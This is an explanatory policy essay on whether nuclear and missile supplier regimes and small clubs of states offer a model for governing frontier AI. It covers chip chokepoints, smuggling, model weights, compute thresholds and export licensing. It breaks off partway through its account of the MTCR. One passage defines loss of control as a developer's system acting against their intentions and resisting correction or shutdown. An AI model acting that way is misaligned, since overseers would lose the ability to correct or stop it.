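# Supplier regimes and small-group clubs as models for governing frontier AI

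## What supplier regimes and small clubs are, and why they are proposed for AI

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree to apply the same restrictions to sensitive goods and technology. The four main ones today, none of them created by treaty, are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Australia Group (chemical and biological materials) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses). Writers on AI policy are interested in such groups because the most capable AI systems depend on chips, data centres and laboratories that are in a few countries, and those countries could in principle agree on restrictions long before the whole world did. Climate economists have made a similar suggestion about carbon emissions.

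### How a supplier regime differs from a treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, is open to all states. It has been in force since 1970, and 191 states have joined it, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its parties take on binding duties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs its safeguards, which check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

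Article III.2 of the treaty forbids parties to supply fissionable material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The article does not specify the equipment, so fifteen states that sold nuclear goods, or might soon do so, met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger to work out what it covered.

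In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the test showed that a buyer could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers, including some outside the NPT, set up the group in 1975. It has no formal secretariat and no general budget. Each government decides under its own law whether a particular sale may go ahead, and the group never votes on it. Because the group has no treaty, it calls the countries in it "participating governments" rather than "members".

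Each regime is built around a control list, the agreed list of items whose export needs a licence. These lists miss some items that matter. Before 1991 Iraq, an NPT party, bought dual-use goods that the nuclear suppliers had not listed and used them to build equipment that was listed. The suppliers added a dual-use list in 1992. In 2004, a year after the MTCR did the same, they added a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or has been told by its government, of a dangerous end use. Some regimes also have a no-undercut rule, a commitment not to sell what another member has refused to sell, at least not without consulting it first. Without such a rule, a state that refuses a sale may lose the order to a competitor. A state can also declare that it will follow a regime's rules without joining, which diplomats call unilateral adherence.

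### From CoCom to the four regimes

An older body, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), had a narrower purpose. Western states used it to keep strategic goods from the communist bloc during the Cold War. When that conflict ended, its members concluded that an East–West embargo was no longer the right basis for export controls. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind CoCom up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept applying its lists at home while they negotiated a successor. Six countries that had cooperated with CoCom from outside joined the talks, followed in September 1995 by Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. This brought the total to 28 states, the "New Forum" described in the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997). There were 33 by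 the time they settled the Arrangement's founding document in July 1996.

About eighteen months after the embargo committee closed, several of its former targets were helping to design its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement declares that it is "not directed against any state or group of states". China has never joined.

The Australia Group began as a response to the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. According to its secretariat's account in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, Australia, 14 other countries and the European Commission formed it in 1985. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began two years later as an understanding among the G7 countries about missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1992, its members extended it to missiles that could carry chemical or biological weapons.

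The table uses the regimes' own figures. The most recent are from May slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) and a June statement by the Australia Group (2026). The count of chemicals is from the Australia Group's *Activities*.

| Regime | Founded | Members | What it controls | China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 governments | Nuclear material, reactors and fuel-cycle plants; dual-use items with nuclear uses | Yes, since 2004 |
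| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | 89 chemical weapons precursors; pathogens and biological agents; dual-use chemical and biological equipment | No |
| MTCR | 1987 | 35 countries | Missiles, rockets and drones, above all those able to carry 500 kg for 300 km; their parts, software and technology | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 countries | Conventional arms; dual-use goods, including electronics, computers and sensors | No |

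India belongs to the three regimes that China does not, but is still outside the one China has joined, which was formed in response to India's nuclear test. Both countries build rockets and reactors, so the capacity to supply them cannot by itself explain which regimes each country belongs to.

These groups' work already relates to AI in limited ways. Wassenaar's dual-use list has categories for electronics and computers. Australia Group participants discussed AI at their 2025 and 2026 plenaries, but have said publicly only that it has benefits and risks.

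### Small clubs and their benefits

A minilateral club is a small group of states that cooperates on a problem without waiting for universal agreement, often keeping some benefits for its members. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes such bodies as selective frameworks among like-minded nations. However, its examples from climate policy are the G20 and the Major Economies Forum, which both include China and the United States. This suggests that members need to share a problem but do not have to be like-minded.

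Club benefits are the gains that a club keeps for its members. Climate economists became interested in them because of free riding. If one country cuts its emissions, every country gets the milder climate, including those that did nothing, so each government has a reason to leave the cuts to others. An agreement does little to change this if countries can stay out without penalty. William Nordhaus and others therefore proposed a club whose members accept a common obligation and penalize outsiders by putting a tariff on imports from them.

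Supplier regimes offer much less of this than the word "club" suggests. The MTCR states that membership does not entitle a government to another member's technology, and its guidelines treat exports to members and to outsiders alike. The Nuclear Suppliers Group likewise applies its conditions of supply to its own participants. A government that joins mostly gains a part in writing the rules, plus information about suspicious buyers and the sales that others have refused. Those are real advantages, but they are weak inducements compared with a tariff. A climate club is meant to draw outsiders in, whereas a supplier regime is mainly meant to keep certain goods from certain recipients. It can do this well enough even if outsiders never join, provided they cannot make the goods themselves or buy them elsewhere. A club for AI could borrow from either model, depending on whether its founders want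 outsiders to join or want to deny them the technology.

### The case for a small group in AI, and the case against

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, which developers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute comes from advanced chips, and their supply chain has chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut others off. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) surveys what international bodies might do about AI. The only existing effort it lists under controlling AI's inputs is the American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

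A trained model is much harder to restrict than the machinery used to produce it. The model consists of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and export licensing cannot undo their release.

The first argument for a small group is that few states hold the chips and the laboratories, so an agreement among a handful of governments would cover most frontier development. Other states' consent is desirable but would add little coverage at the start. The second argument is speed. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that negotiating and ratifying conventions is slow, and will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, whereas narrow coalitions with the relevant capabilities can sometimes move sooner. Nuclear history offers some support. The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission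 in 1946, but it came to nothing after the Soviet Union vetoed the American plan put before it, and the IAEA was established more than a decade after Hiroshima. Backovsky and Bryson defend nuclear governance as a model for AI in *Going Nuclear?*, but even they write that AI cannot wait that long.

Small groups can also be slow. Backovsky and Bryson describe the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a Canadian and French initiative and had 29 members when they wrote in 2023. They report that at its 2022 meeting in Tokyo, the governments spent an inordinate amount of time trying to persuade one member to accept another country's application, and failed. Bryson was one of the partnership's experts, so this is a frustrated insider's account, but the same problem can arise in any group that requires consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement all do, so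 one government can hold up 34 others as easily as 190.

Fast change is also a less clear argument for a small group than it first appears. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that is roughly right, many more states will soon be able to afford a capability that only a few can afford now. A club of today's holders might keep control of the frontier but lose control of capabilities a few years behind it, some of which may still be dangerous.

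The main objection is that the risks extend beyond a club's members. Ho and colleagues point out that people use AI products across borders and that accidents and misuse can affect other countries, so national regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home. The same reasoning applies to a club, because its rules bind only its members. If a laboratory outside the club publishes a model's weights, people inside can download them the same day.

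Outsiders bear these risks but have no say in the rules. Supplier regimes partly address this by publishing their lists and inviting everyone to use them. The Australia Group reports that many non-members do, but fewer commit formally. When Albania and Montenegro declared unilateral adherence in 2025, they were the first to do so since Kazakhstan ten years before. Perhaps governments are willing to use a good technical list but see little point in pledging themselves to a body where they have no vote. Backovsky and Bryson credit the success of nuclear governance to American leadership combined with a legitimate global institution, and give the example of the IAEA's director contradicting Washington over Iraq in 2003. A supplier regime would probably not do that, since it consists of the suppliers and has no independent inspectorate.

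States that dislike a club can also start their own. The Carnegie Endowment paper warned in 2024 that a patchwork of separate institutions lets dissatisfied governments pick the forum that suits them or build a rival one. That risk became more concrete in July 2026, when the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was founded in Shanghai on China's initiative.

The paper recommends universal bodies for some functions and small ones for others. The nuclear case fits this pattern, since the suppliers' group works out the details of a duty that 191 states have accepted by treaty. An AI club would have no such treaty. It would be closer to the MTCR, whose members had to define the purpose of their controls as well as the list of controlled items. Outsiders would therefore have less reason to see the AI club's rules as applying something they had already agreed to.

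### An allied club and a club of all holders

The biggest choice in designing such a club is whether to include China. An allied club here means the United States and its partners, without China. CoCom is the obvious precedent. A recent and looser example is the Pax Silica declaration on AI and semiconductor supply chains. The United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and several others announced it in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.

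A club of all holders includes every state with frontier compute and laboratories, among them the United States and China. Its closest nuclear counterpart is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which lists both Russia and the United States among its seven earliest participants, dated 1974, in the middle of the Cold War. China joined thirty years later. Backovsky and Bryson lean towards this second kind of club. In reply to a US official who had called the Global Partnership "a good counter to China", they argue that if China's AI policy were really the concern, a G20-style body would be a better venue than a G7 one.

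Even setting China aside, the two clubs would not need the same members. The Netherlands is very important to an allied club because it can refuse to export chipmaking equipment, but it is less important to a club of all holders, which needs the states where the frontier laboratories are.

The two also suit different risks. One is the spread of dangerous capabilities to third parties, for instance through a model that helps a terrorist group make a chemical weapon. Supplier regimes typically address this kind of risk, and an allied club can do much to limit it as long as third parties have no other supplier. China, however, is a possible alternative supplier of both chips and models. A club of all holders would close that gap if its members kept to the rules.

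Loss of control is a different kind of danger, in which developers build a system that acts against their intentions and that they cannot correct or stop. Ho and colleagues note that making systems behave as intended in new situations is hard and may get harder. Export controls do little about this directly, because the hazard arises in the developer's own laboratory. Common rules on training and testing would help. An allied club could impose them on its own laboratories, but an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm its members just as much, which is the main reason to want every holder of the technology in the club.

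Unsafe racing is the risk that each holder skimps on precautions for fear that the other will get ahead. Ho and colleagues observe that the geopolitical rewards of AI may put states off regulating it, and that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. An allied club might calm competition among its members, but it could easily worsen the race between the United States and China, since a state cut off from chips has a strong reason to hurry. Denying chips to rivals could also lengthen the members' lead and give them time to be careful, but export rules don't oblige them to use that time for precautions rather than for going faster.

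The four existing regimes are therefore a better precedent for the first of these risks than for the other two. They govern what members sell abroad, and none limits what a member may build for itself. A club of all holders would have to limit what its members build, and because they are rivals, each would want some way to check on the others. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they add that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

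## How concentrated frontier AI is, and how long that lasts

Suppliers can keep a technology from others under three conditions. There must be few sources, or a buyer refused by one will go to another. Substitutes must be poor, so that the buyer cannot make do with something older or home-made. Transfers must also be visible enough for the suppliers to notice smuggling, or cheating by one of the suppliers.

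Advanced chips meet these conditions much better than trained models do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by nineteen researchers, argues for governing AI through its hardware. It rates compute high for how easy it is to detect, measure and withhold from others, and for how few firms supply it. Trained models also come from few firms, but the paper rates them only medium for how easy they are to withhold, and low for detection and measurement.

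### From lithography machines to finished chips

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A chipmaker without them can use older machines and print a layer in several passes, but this is slower and costs more. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, relies on the older machines. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced machines before 2030. Until then, it expects TSMC of Taiwan to keep fitting about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area.

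TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. SMIC is a real but poor alternative. It gets fewer working chips from each wafer, and JP Morgan estimates that it needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished processor for Huawei, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware. Even so, SMIC may have more capacity than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated in 2025 that SMIC could make tens of millions of computing dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) a year if it gave all its advanced lines to Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

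The tighter constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Tom's Hardware reports that South Korean firms dominate the recent generations. Epoch estimates that about a third of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and that half will use a slower kind of memory instead. This constraint is loosening. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. It also expects Nvidia to get more computation out of each gigabyte over those two years, so the gap in the total computing power of the chips produced should narrow much less.

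Chip design looks less concentrated than it did. *Computing Power* put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%, while Stanford HAI puts its share of all AI compute at just over 60%. The Stanford figure is lower partly because it includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The difference hardly matters for a club of governments, since all three companies are under US jurisdiction.

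Lithography, fabrication, memory and design therefore have few suppliers and poor substitutes, although China has leverage of its own over some of the minerals they need. But *Computing Power* concedes that chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

### Data centres, model weights and know-how

The chips are easier to detect once thousands of them are installed in one place. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs its own power and cooling, so most are easy to find on satellite images. Epoch has estimated, for instance, that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A government might still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images do not show which models a data centre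 runs.

Few laboratories can produce the most capable models, but the weights are hard to control because a copy works as well as the original and needs far less compute to run than training the model did. Thieves can also take weights that a company never published. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI companies. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company then met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a capable state.

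Know-how is even harder to contain. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Nuclear suppliers could tolerate leaks of this kind, because a state that knew how to design a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium. An AI developer who reads about a new algorithm likewise still needs chips to train a model, but one who downloads published weights can skip that training run. *Computing Power* acknowledges that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to this, although it otherwise presents the comparison with uranium enrichment as encouraging.

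### Counting suppliers: the comparison with nuclear goods

Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. He writes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3 companies.

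Belfield gives no source, but the nuclear range appears seven months earlier in an appendix to *Computing Power*, which cites a 2019 handbook, *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation*, edited by James Doyle. The AI half of the comparison changed from one source to the next. In the appendix, "some steps" have a single company. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of the paper, some steps have one to three companies, and Belfield writes that many do.

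The contrast still holds under the looser wording, since ASML is a sole supplier and TSMC is nearly one, but it is less clear what the contrast proves. Governments issue export licences, so the number of sources depends on how many countries have manufacturers, and six manufacturers in one country count as one source. And if the handbook's range is right, the nuclear suppliers have run controls on some items with dozens of manufacturers, which suggests that extreme concentration helps a supplier regime but isn't required.

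### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the latest estimate by country, based on customs records and data on domestic production. It reported in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. An older Epoch estimate, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, but it covered clusters of AI processors rather than all AI chips, so the two estimates can't be compared to tell whether China's share fell.

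Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But much of the world's compute is not used by the leading AI laboratories. A club that monitored only those laboratories would miss companies that have enough hardware for a large training run but have so far used it for other purposes.

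China's production of AI chips is a small fraction of America's. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia model that began shipping in 2022. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese rival, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but a few more firms of that size would not close the gap. China's share of the world's compute is larger than its share of production because it has also bought and smuggled in chips from abroad.

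### Smuggling, renting and copying

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch used two methods. The first adds up the missing chips described in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up that total to account for undetected cases. The largest known case is a US indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The medians are fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but they rest on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch's 90% range for the total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

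Trade statistics suggest the same thing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some chip transfers can thus be detected, though often too late to stop them.

How serious the smuggling is depends on what the controls are for. The smuggled chips come to about 3% of the world's stock, which would not close the gap between China and the United States. But if one buyer had gathered them all, it would have had about as much hardware as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the time. Much of the trade that reporters found was in lots of dozens or hundreds of chips.

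Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally permit. Renting weakens control less than smuggling does, because the data centre's owner can cut the customer off. But cutting off access helps only if the owner knows who the customer is and acts before the training run ends, since the customer can take the finished weights home.

Getting a finished model is easier than building one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Frontier capabilities have thus usually become available to everyone within months, but the next dangerous one may not spread as fast, because developers choose whether to publish their models.

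A developer can copy some of the abilities of a model it cannot download. In distillation, it sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The owner can close suspicious accounts, but such traffic may look much like ordinary use. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but the copier still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

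Better algorithms erode control even if nobody smuggles or copies anything, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the level that Belfield says has emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the compute needed after *t* years is 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ.

| Yearly improvement | Needed today | After one year | After two years |
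|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1e26 FLOP | 3.3e25 | 1.1e25 |
| 6 times | 1e26 FLOP | 1.7e25 | 2.8e24 |

At either rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below a fixed threshold of 1e26 almost at once. After two years at the slower rate, it is about half the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

An H100 performs about 2e15 low-precision operations a second, so a 100-day training run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 17,000 chips if each runs at a third of that speed. Two years later, the same capability takes about 1,900 chips at the slower rate and fewer than 500 at the faster. In 2024, a dealer in China's grey market told the *New York Times* about a single order for 2,000 chips, according to Epoch's smuggling report. Controls that can stop someone from secretly collecting 17,000 chips may well fail to stop them from collecting 500.

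A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would have to fall 9-fold or 36-fold in two years and would cover many developers whose models pose no particular danger. Belfield says that governments instead intend to raise the threshold over time, so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. That makes sense if the worry is what the newest models might do. Keeping one known capability, such as help with a biological weapon, out of more hands would require a falling threshold, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

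The rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of a tenfold fall every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, which is close to the slower rate in the table. The table's two rates give answers that differ by a factor of 4 after two years and 16 after four. It is also hard to tell when a smaller model has matched a larger one. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly through careful selection of training data. But those benchmarks don't cover every capability, and a model's size is not the same as its training compute.

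The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch. If that continued and efficiency tripled each year, the share of the world's new compute needed to reach a given capability would fall about 56-fold in two years.

### Whether delay is worth having

All this supports the view that non-proliferation is the wrong model. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, calls the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel and argues that a cartel works only if its members control something that others can get only from them. In the nuclear case, this is enriched uranium and plutonium. In the essay's view, AI has no equivalent, because knowledge can be copied without limit, trained models are software that companies want to sell widely, and a few firms'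 dominance in chips is temporary, with export controls helping to end it by giving buyers a reason to develop substitutes. The essay adds that states will need the restricted chips much less if open models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that restricting chips substantially limits rogue actors, because compute determines what an AI system can do much as the quantity of fissile material affects a weapon's yield. This is plausible for training frontier models but too strong as a claim about rogue actors in general, since a terrorist group doesn't need to train a model if it can download one.

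The better reply to AI Frontiers is that export controls can be useful even if they only delay others. *Computing Power* suggests that controls on chips may determine when others get a capability rather than whether they do, and that society would have to use the time to prepare. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls cause such a delay. It also argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, the delay is more valuable than AI Frontiers allows, because a lead in AI is worth something for as long as it lasts, even if the follower is certain to reach the same level later.

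So the disagreement is mostly about how long the delay is and what anyone can do with it. For chips the delay looks like years. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so the "temporary" lead would last at least the rest of this decade. Frontier training may also keep getting harder to afford while older capabilities get cheaper. Belfield thought in 2024 that a training run of 2e29 FLOP was possible by 2030, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. He also said that some developments would undo his argument, including performance no longer rising with compute, much better algorithms, and ways to spread training across many sites.

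For published models, the delay is closer to the four to seven months estimated for open-weight models. That may be long enough to fix software flaws that a new model has found, but it is very short for building defences against a new biological threat. If the laboratory that publishes the model is outside the club, members can lengthen the delay mainly by restricting the laboratory's supply of chips, which works more slowly and less reliably for capabilities that need less compute.

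## How the four supplier regimes work

Controlling a technology's chokepoints delays its spread only if licensing offices in dozens of countries, working under different laws, answer similar requests in a similar way. The four supplier regimes try to achieve this consistency through published guidelines. These are political commitments that no court can enforce, and an exporter has to follow them only once its own government has written them into national law.

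Suppose a manufacturer in a country that belongs to all four regimes wants to sell a computer-controlled machine tool to an engineering firm abroad. The firm could use it to make pump parts or parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

### Checking the control list

The manufacturer first looks for the tool on its government's control list, which usually combines the lists of several regimes. Machine tools appear on the dual-use list in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). Whether a tool is controlled depends partly on how accurately it positions its moving parts, and the guidelines specify how to measure this. For example, the tool and the measuring equipment must stay at the same ambient temperature for 12 hours beforehand, and the equipment must be at least four times as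 accurate as the tool. This detail means that separate licensing offices can reach the same answer without consulting each other, but nobody has yet defined a dangerous AI capability so precisely.

The nuclear suppliers' other list, the Trigger List, covers items especially designed or prepared for making or processing nuclear material. It gives examples and leaves governments room to interpret them. The dual-use list is definitive, and the group limited it to items that are "significant" and "controllable", according to the account of its rules in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). AI chips would meet the "controllable" test more easily than model weights.

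An exporter can't avoid the controls by building a controlled part into an uncontrolled product. The nuclear suppliers and the Australia Group tell governments to consider whether the part is the main element of the product and whether the buyer could feasibly remove it. A similar rule for AI would cover a server full of restricted chips.

The exemption for published software is a bigger gap. The nuclear suppliers exempt software "in the public domain", meaning software its makers have released without restricting its further spread. If an AI club copied this exemption, a developer could take a model out of the club's control by publishing the weights.

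### Goods that are not on the list

If the tool is slightly less accurate than the list requires, the manufacturer still has to consider the catch-all control. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), an exporter needs a licence if the government tells it that an item may be for a chemical or biological weapon. If the exporter knows this from its own dealings, it must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

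The Nuclear Suppliers Group's catch-all applies to unlisted items that are or may be intended for work on a nuclear explosive. The rule for listed items is broader, because governments should also refuse to supply those items to nuclear fuel plants outside safeguards. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) record that its members agreed a statement on unlisted dual-use goods in 2003. The statement mainly concerns military uses in countries under arms embargoes.

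These controls work only if someone knows what the buyer intends. That is hard to know with a machine tool and would be harder with AI chips, because the same data centre can train a customer-service model one month and a hacking model the next. A buyer's truthful statement at the time of sale may become outdated while the chips are still useful.

### The licensing decision

The tool in the example is on the list, so the manufacturer applies for a licence. The regimes give governments different tests to apply.

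| Items | What the exporting government should look for |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, Trigger List | Formal assurances from the buyer's government; safeguards on all nuclear activities if that state has no nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use list | No unacceptable risk of diversion to a nuclear explosive, an unsafeguarded fuel plant or terrorism |
| Australia Group | No intended use in chemical or biological weapons or terrorism; no significant risk of diversion |
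| MTCR, Category I | A strong presumption of refusal, whatever the purpose |
| MTCR, Category II | Case-by-case assessment |
| Wassenaar | No contribution to military capabilities that undermine regional or international security, as each state judges this |

For the machine tool, the government should get a written statement of how and where the buyer will use it. The buyer must also promise not to use the tool, "or any replica thereof", in a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded fuel plant. The promise covers replicas because a buyer may want one machine in order to copy it. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also get an assurance that nobody will pass the tool to a third country without the supplier's consent.

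The guidelines then list factors to consider, such as whether the buyer has used illegal procurement channels or diverted earlier purchases, and whether its country has effective export controls. They don't assign weights to these factors, so two careful governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer.

The Australia Group calls the decision the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the government concerned, and allows faster licensing for destinations with excellent non-proliferation records. The nuclear suppliers say they have refused few NPT parties and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. They give no figures, and the document in which they make this claim is partly intended to answer complaints that the group deprives others of technology.

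### When another member has already refused

If the government refuses the licence, the engineering firm can approach a manufacturer in another member country. The no-undercut rule is meant to address this. Since 1992 the nuclear suppliers have notified one another when they refuse dual-use exports, and a member that receives a request for the same item is expected to consult the refusing government before approving it. The United States runs their information-sharing system.

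The Australia Group has a similar rule and defines when two exports are "essentially identical". For equipment, this means the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee. The rule stops applying once a refusal expires or the refusing government withdraws it, and it never covers refusals under a catch-all control. Because the consignee must be the same, a buyer could avoid the rule by setting up a second company. This gap would matter in a similar rule for AI chips, which smugglers already buy through intermediaries.

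MTCR members likewise consult before approving what another has refused. The government that refused first has no veto in any of these regimes. The second can still approve the sale after consulting, so the rule mostly adds delay, an exchange of information and some diplomatic awkwardness.

When one member of the Wassenaar Arrangement refuses a sale, the others do not have to refuse similar sales, or even consult that member before approving them. A member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal only has to notify the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The government that refused may therefore learn of the sale only after the buyer has started using the goods.

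This weak duty applies only to items on Wassenaar's Sensitive and Very Sensitive lists. For those items, members report each refusal separately and name the buyer. For the rest of the dual-use list, they report refusals in bulk twice a year, and the standard report includes the destination country but not the buyer. Knowing that another member refused a machine tool to someone in a certain country gives a licensing officer little help in deciding on a new application.

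An AI club would need at least the Australia Group's version of the no-undercut rule. It would also need a wider definition of "the same buyer" that covers parent companies and cloud customers.

### Who checks afterwards

None of the four regimes has inspectors. Nobody from a regime visits the engineering firm to see what it is making with the tool, and nobody audits the members' licensing offices. According to the IAEA document, the nuclear suppliers also play no active part in verifying the declarations of non-member countries that follow the guidelines.

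The IAEA inspects nuclear material and facilities under agreements with the states concerned, and the suppliers rely on those agreements. Since 1992 the suppliers have required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their current and future nuclear activities as a condition of significant new exports of Trigger List items. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) allow exceptions for transfers that are essential to the safe operation of existing safeguarded facilities. Contracts signed by 3 April 1992 are also exempt. In 2008 the suppliers made a much larger exception for India, allowing sales to its safeguarded civilian facilities although it has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT.

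Under the guidelines, if inspections break down, the supplier and the buyer should agree on other ways to verify how the buyer is using the goods. If the buyer refuses, it should let the supplier take back the goods, along with any Trigger List items derived from them.

The machine tool gets much less scrutiny than a reactor would. IAEA safeguards cover nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, so a supplier of dual-use equipment depends mainly on the buyer's promises and on what its own officials and intelligence services find out. Suppliers of AI chips would be in the same position, without any body like the IAEA. A club that wanted to know what its members or customers were doing with the chips would have to set up its own inspections.

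### The 500 kg and 300 km threshold

Category I of the MTCR covers complete rockets, missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems and production facilities. The MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items. Members are not to authorise any exports of the production facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

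Missiles with the same range but a smaller payload fall into Category II, according to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses dual-use exports. Category II also includes many materials and components, and governments have more freedom to approve exports in this category.

A licensing officer cannot rely on the range in a sales brochure, because the same missile flies further with a lighter payload. The speed *v* of a simple rocket when its fuel runs out is roughly

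*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass at launch and *m*₁ the mass without fuel. If we ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns, the maximum range is about *v*²/*g*, with *g* at 9.81 metres per second squared.

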